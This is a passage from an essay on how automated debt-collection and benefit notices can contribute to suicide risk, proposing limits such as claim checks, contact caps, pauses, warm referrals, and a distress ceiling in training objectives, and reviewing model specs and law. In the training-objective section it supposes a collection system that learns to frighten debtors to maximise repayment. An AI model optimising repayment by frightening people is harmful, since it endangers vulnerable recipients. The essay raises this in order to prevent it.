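An agency may not hear of many of the deaths its notices contributed to. Benefit records can show that someone has died without giving the cause, and an inquest may take months. Bond and Holkar cite a study of 100 inquest reports, which mentioned debt as a relevant factor in 11% of men's suicides and 5% of women's. In some of the other cases, perhaps nobody asked about letters.

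When the agency does learn of a suicide, reviewers should establish what it sent the person, whether the debt was real, whether they tried to get help and what staff already knew. Reviewers should read all the messages together, because each can look acceptable alone. Peart and colleagues describe a similar problem in a government study of domestic killings. In six of the reviews it covered, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

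The reviews also need to include people nobody had marked as vulnerable. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

Reviewers must also find out who else is getting the same letter under the same rule, and be able to pause the letter for all of them. Services Australia's predecessor looked into individual cases but kept using the calculation. In 2018, Bond and Holkar called for the reports that coroners write to help prevent future deaths to be collected centrally each year. If a bereaved family told one agency about a deadline that nobody could explain, a national collection could show that several organisations had set similar ones.

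## Limits on what automated systems may send

Testing can help the hypothetical benefits agency find its worst letters, but the agency still has to decide which messages it will never send, even if they would bring in money. The strength of the evidence for the seven limits below varies widely. Some of the least tested limits cost so little that a sender should probably adopt them anyway.

### Check the claim first

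A sender shouldn't tell someone that she owes money or has broken a rule until it has checked the claim against records that can settle it. Robodebt is the best evidence for this limit. The case for the limit doesn't depend on any link with suicide, because a false demand wrongs the person who gets it even if it doesn't upset her.

If an officer takes 20 minutes to check each of the agency's 100,000 cases, the checks take about 33,000 hours. At £25 an hour that costs roughly £830,000, or 2% of the £40 million the agency is asking for. If 3% of the debts are false, the checks prevent 3,000 false demands worth £1.2 million. An agency that can't afford this could check only the cases in which its rule often fails, such as people with two jobs.

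Delay can also harm a carer, because her overpayment grows while nobody tells her about it. The agency can write at once if it asks a question instead of making a demand: "Our records suggest you earned more than the limit in May. Is this right?" Robodebt's first letters also asked people to confirm a figure, so a question protects the carer only if the agency doesn't assume she owes a debt when she fails to reply.

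### Put the way forward at the top

Bond and Holkar want firms to put offers of help above the balance and any penalties in debt letters. People's accounts of reading these letters are enough evidence to justify such a small change, but not to claim that it would reduce suicides.

A sender that uses a language model can write the essential sentences itself, covering the amount, the deadline, how to dispute the debt and how to get more time, and let the model vary only the rest. This takes little extra work. The letters will be less personal, but a person will have read the essential information before it reaches the recipient.

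### Cap contact across debts and channels

The average client of the debt charity StepChange had 5.8 unsecured debts, according to 2017 figures that Bond and Holkar cite. Even one message a week about each debt would mean nearly six a week.

A lender can start by counting every call, text, email and letter to a customer. Bond wants firms that own several brands to count across all of them. Counting across separate firms is harder. Credit reference agencies could keep a shared tally that each collector's software checks before it sends anything. But the collector with the fastest software might use up the customer's weekly limit, so a clothing catalogue's reminder could block a landlord's warning. Messages about debts that put someone's home or heating at risk would need priority.

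Many people say heavy contact makes them feel harassed, but the research doesn't support any particular number of contacts as safe. A cap would also lead some people to pay later or hear about a fee too late. Regulators would need to change some of their own rules, which often require creditors to post letters to customers who are already in touch with them.

### Send when someone can answer

Robinhood's demand at 3:26 a.m. is an extreme case of bad timing. If an email arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the phone line doesn't reopen until 9 a.m. on Monday, the recipient can't call anyone about it for 64 hours.

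A phone line helps recipients only if they can get through. Suppose one in ten recipients calls, each call takes 12 minutes, and the agency has 50 staff who each spend six hours a day on the phone. The staff can take 1,500 calls a day, so the agency can send about 15,000 notices a day. If it sent all 100,000 at once, staff would need almost seven working days to answer the calls.

None of the debt research described so far tested delivery times, so this limit is based mostly on common sense. It delays the agency by a week or so. Fraud alerts and other messages that people must act on immediately should be exempt.

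### Let a person pause the process

Recipients should be able to reach someone with the power to stop the letters, calls, penalties and interest in their case. Under Robodebt, staff couldn't stop automated calls to a woman with a brain injury. Cases like hers illustrate the risk, but they don't measure how much harm this power would prevent. Whoever holds it also needs new information and enough time, or they may repeat the software's mistake, as a Meta moderator apparently did.

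The rules for bailiffs in England show how a power to pause can fail. Bailiffs must stop and refer the case back to the creditor if the debtor is vulnerable. But Bond and Holkar point out that the regulations don't clearly define "vulnerable", so a frightened person may have to argue about her health with the bailiff who has come to collect the money.

It would be simpler to give a 30-day pause to anyone who asks. If 20,000 of the agency's recipients ask for one, and borrowing costs the agency 5% a year, the delay costs

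20,000 × £400 × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ £33,000

The agency would also have to pay for staff time and would lose any money it could not recover from people who used the month to avoid being found.

### Make a warm referral after a disclosure

(In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123 at any hour. In the US, people can call or text 988.)

When a recipient discloses suicidal thoughts, the system should stop asking for money and connect her to a trained person who can make a warm referral. It shouldn't restart collection on a timer afterwards. The argument for warm referrals is that many people can't face telling a second stranger. This is convincing, but it isn't trial evidence that warm referrals prevent more suicide attempts than helpline numbers do.

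Much of the cost may fall on other organisations. Bond warns that specialist services often lack money and struggle to meet demand. Banks' own specialist teams, if understaffed, can leave people on hold for a long time. A lender that automates its calls and passes every disclosure to a charity ought to help pay for the charity's work.

### Count harm in the training objective

A collection system that learns only from repayment may learn to frighten people. Developers can subtract a penalty for harm, but then they have to put a price on it. Suppose one script collects £60 a call on average and leaves 4% of people severely distressed, while a gentler one collects £55 and leaves 1% severely distressed. With a penalty of w pounds for each severely distressed person, the gentler script wins only if

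55 − 0.01w > 60 − 0.04w, which means w > £167

The money a script brings in could still outweigh any penalty for causing distress. A ceiling on distress avoids this. If developers train the system to collect as much as possible while keeping severe distress below 2%, a harsher script that exceeds the limit is ruled out however much it earns.

In this example the ceiling costs £5 a call, plus the cost of surveying people. The ceiling works only if the survey reaches the most distressed people. None of the research on AI negotiators tested such a ceiling on real debtors.

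### Protect everyone or screen for risk

A sender could apply these limits to everyone, or try to find the people most at risk and protect only them. Bond and Holkar favour changing the process for everyone, which they call *universal design*.

In an English survey, 3% of people in problem debt had attempted suicide in the past year. If the same share of the agency's 100,000 recipients attempt suicide in the coming year, that is 3,000 people. Suppose the agency has a screening test with 80% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 80% of those 3,000, and 90% *specificity*, meaning it does not flag 90% of everyone else. Both figures are invented, and they are probably generous given how poorly researchers can predict suicide.

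| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 87,300 | 87,900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Only one flag in five is correct, and the test misses 600 people. A stricter test with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 2,170 people, more than half of them correctly, but would miss 1,800. Predicting deaths is harder. At the Swedish rate, about 62 recipients would die by suicide within a year. The original test would flag about 50 of them, along with almost 10,000 other people.

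Screening could still prevent more attempts than better letters. Suppose better letters for everyone prevent a share u of the 3,000 attempts, while a phone call to each flagged person prevents a share t of the 2,400. The calls prevent more if

2,400t > 3,000u, which means t > 1.25u

That isn't a hard standard to meet, since a good conversation may well help more than a reworded letter. But 12,100 half-hour calls take about 6,000 hours, while rewording a letter costs about the same for one recipient as for 100,000. The experiment with cancelled medical debts also suggests that kind phone calls don't always help.

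The agency should therefore apply the limits that are easy to apply to everyone, and use flags only to offer extra help, never to treat the 87,900 people without flags as safe to threaten.

It can also ask everyone whether anything makes the letter hard to deal with. In the research that Bond summarises, only 19% of vulnerable customers who told a financial firm about their circumstances said the firm had encouraged them to. An open question lets people decide what to reveal, though many will still say nothing.

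### Looking for risk in bank data

A bank may know that a customer is in trouble before her family does. Bond lists signs a bank could look for, including a sharp fall in income, growing overdraft use, missed rent, utility or credit payments, and payments to collection agencies. The charity wants banks to use such signs to offer help early, and points out that firms already analyse the same data for marketing, fraud protection and debt collection.

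There is a precedent in gambling. Lloyds was among the first banks to look for customers at risk of gambling harm. Santander and HSBC now do the same and offer those customers support. Early evidence suggests that customers are likely to welcome such messages if they are carefully worded. One person who had gambled with borrowed money told the charity that the pattern would not have been hard to spot.

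But suicidal thoughts, unlike gambling, don't show up directly in bank records, and all of Bond's signs indicate money trouble. Suppose a bank has a million customers who resemble the adults in the English survey, and it can flag everyone in problem debt. The flag would be a good way to find people who need debt help but a poor way to find people who are suicidal. Of the 70,000 people flagged, 2,100 will attempt suicide in a year, as will about 7,400 of the other 930,000 customers. This means that 97% of the people flagged won't attempt suicide that year, and the flag misses more than three-quarters of those who will.

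Even a correct guess creates a privacy problem. A woman who has told nobody about her suicidal thoughts could learn from a text that her bank suspects them. She might reasonably fear that the bank will refuse her a loan, and she might stop using her account for anything revealing. Bond and Holkar warned in 2018 that firms could use this kind of analysis to mistreat vulnerable people, and that messages based on their data could make customers feel harassed. They asked regulators to look at the ethics. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain gives health information extra protection, and a record that someone is probably suicidal would almost certainly qualify.

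A bank could provide most of the benefit without guessing about suicide. It could write, "Your wages haven't come in this month. Would you like to pause your loan payment?" It could also withhold the flag from its lending and collections teams and let customers opt out. Bond accepts that banks need more research, and advice from people with experience of debt and suicidality, before they go further.

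### Developers' rules for their models

Companies that build language models publish documents describing how the models should behave. These documents affect what a sender can make a model write, if the model follows them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the instructions a model receives. The *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. The root rules are OpenAI's own, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A lender that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model is a developer and its customer is a user, so the lender's instructions outrank the customer's. The February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) required the model to obey developers and users except in certain categories that called for refusal or extra caution. Its examples of harmful instructions include requests for help with self-harm. A lender's instruction to ask for payment twice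 before ending a chat probably wouldn't fall into any of these categories.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the ranking basically unchanged. However, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. Users can override rules at that level, and since developers outrank users, a lender presumably can too. Mowshowitz regrets the change but says it may make no practical difference.

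A person who receives an automated letter is not a user of the model that wrote it, because she never typed anything. In an explanation of its Model Spec published in March 2026, OpenAI listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, but said this part of the document does not directly instruct the model. The October revision comes closer to covering her. One of its five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

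Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution generally ranks ethics above helpfulness, so Claude should put concern for people above a business's wish to frighten them into paying. Claude should direct a user to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever a business has told it. Under the constitution, Claude should also be considerate towards people who aren't giving it instructions, which would seem to include a letter's recipient, although there is no specific rule about such letters.

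Both documents protect the woman more clearly once she replies in the chat window than when she opens the letter. Neither can replace the sender's own limits, because a model writing one polite letter may be given no sign that the debt is false or that this is her fifth message of the week. A sender can also use another developer's model, or frighten people with a simple template.

### What current law covers

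The EU's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's credit and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but it doesn't mention debt collection. The Act might not cover even a system like Robodebt, because it isn't meant to apply to software that only follows rules people wrote, such as dividing a salary by 26.

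Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A system that learned to frighten poor people might break this ban, but a lender would argue that paying a debt is not distorted behaviour. The amendment's new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so they don't affect debt letters.

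Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but people who have consented can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

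These rights could help the carer if software alone decides that she must repay her benefit. They help much less with a midnight reminder of a debt that an officer has approved, because the reminder isn't a new decision. A sender might also have an employee click "approve" on each case and then claim that a human decided. That claim should fail if the employee never really looks at the case, but the carer would find it difficult to prove that the employee didn't look.

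California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. But it exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. New York has a similar law with a similar exemption. A lender may therefore have no duty under either law to have its chatbot respond when a borrower discloses suicidal thoughts, although some borrowers are likely to do so.

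None of these laws limits the total number of messages a person can receive from different creditors, or requires a sender to have someone available when a notice arrives. The American call limit and Britain's Consumer Duty partly fill this gap for private debts, but not for notices from a benefits office.

### Objections to the limits

Gentler wording can hide serious consequences. Bond and Holkar note that, unlike most debts, unpaid council tax in England can lead to prison. Leaving out a serious risk to spare someone's feelings would be dishonest, and that person might lose the chance to avoid it. The letter should state the consequence, when it could happen and how to prevent it: "If we don't hear from you by 14 March, we may ask a court to order you to pay. You can stop this by offering an amount you can afford." If readers of the new letter are less likely than readers of the old one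 to know what happens when they don't pay, the sender should rewrite it.

Some people may still pay only when they are frightened, so a sender that stops making threats could lose money it is owed. When the sender is a public agency, taxpayers bear the loss. However, some of the money that threats bring in comes from people who owe nothing.

Another objection is that special treatment is paternalistic. A customer with depression may be able to handle a bill, and may resent a bank that delays it or speaks to her as if she were fragile. In the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

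This is a good argument against withholding information from people because they have been flagged, but it is much weaker against protections that everyone gets. A cap on calls doesn't imply that anyone is fragile, and people can decline a pause or an offer of help. A sender could ask people in advance whether to hold their letters or send copies to a relative if it knows they are in hospital. If someone hasn't said, a short delay is usually easier to put right than a missed deadline, provided that the deadline is extended too.

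Human staff harm people too. In the 2017 survey of collections staff that Bond cites, 37% felt they hadn't had enough training to deal with suicidal customers, and a quarter would be unsure what to do if they thought a customer might attempt suicide. Sometimes a firm doesn't learn that a customer disclosed suicidal thoughts until it reviews recorded calls or receives a complaint. One person with six creditors found four of them "absolutely lovely" and the other two awful. Some people may also feel less ashamed dealing with software.

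Replacing automated systems with people would therefore not be enough, and most of these limits should apply to human collectors too. But one harsh collector can speak to only a few dozen people a day, while a bad rule in software can reach 100,000 overnight. Software also lets a sender that finds a frightening sentence in its letters remove it from all of them before the next batch goes out.
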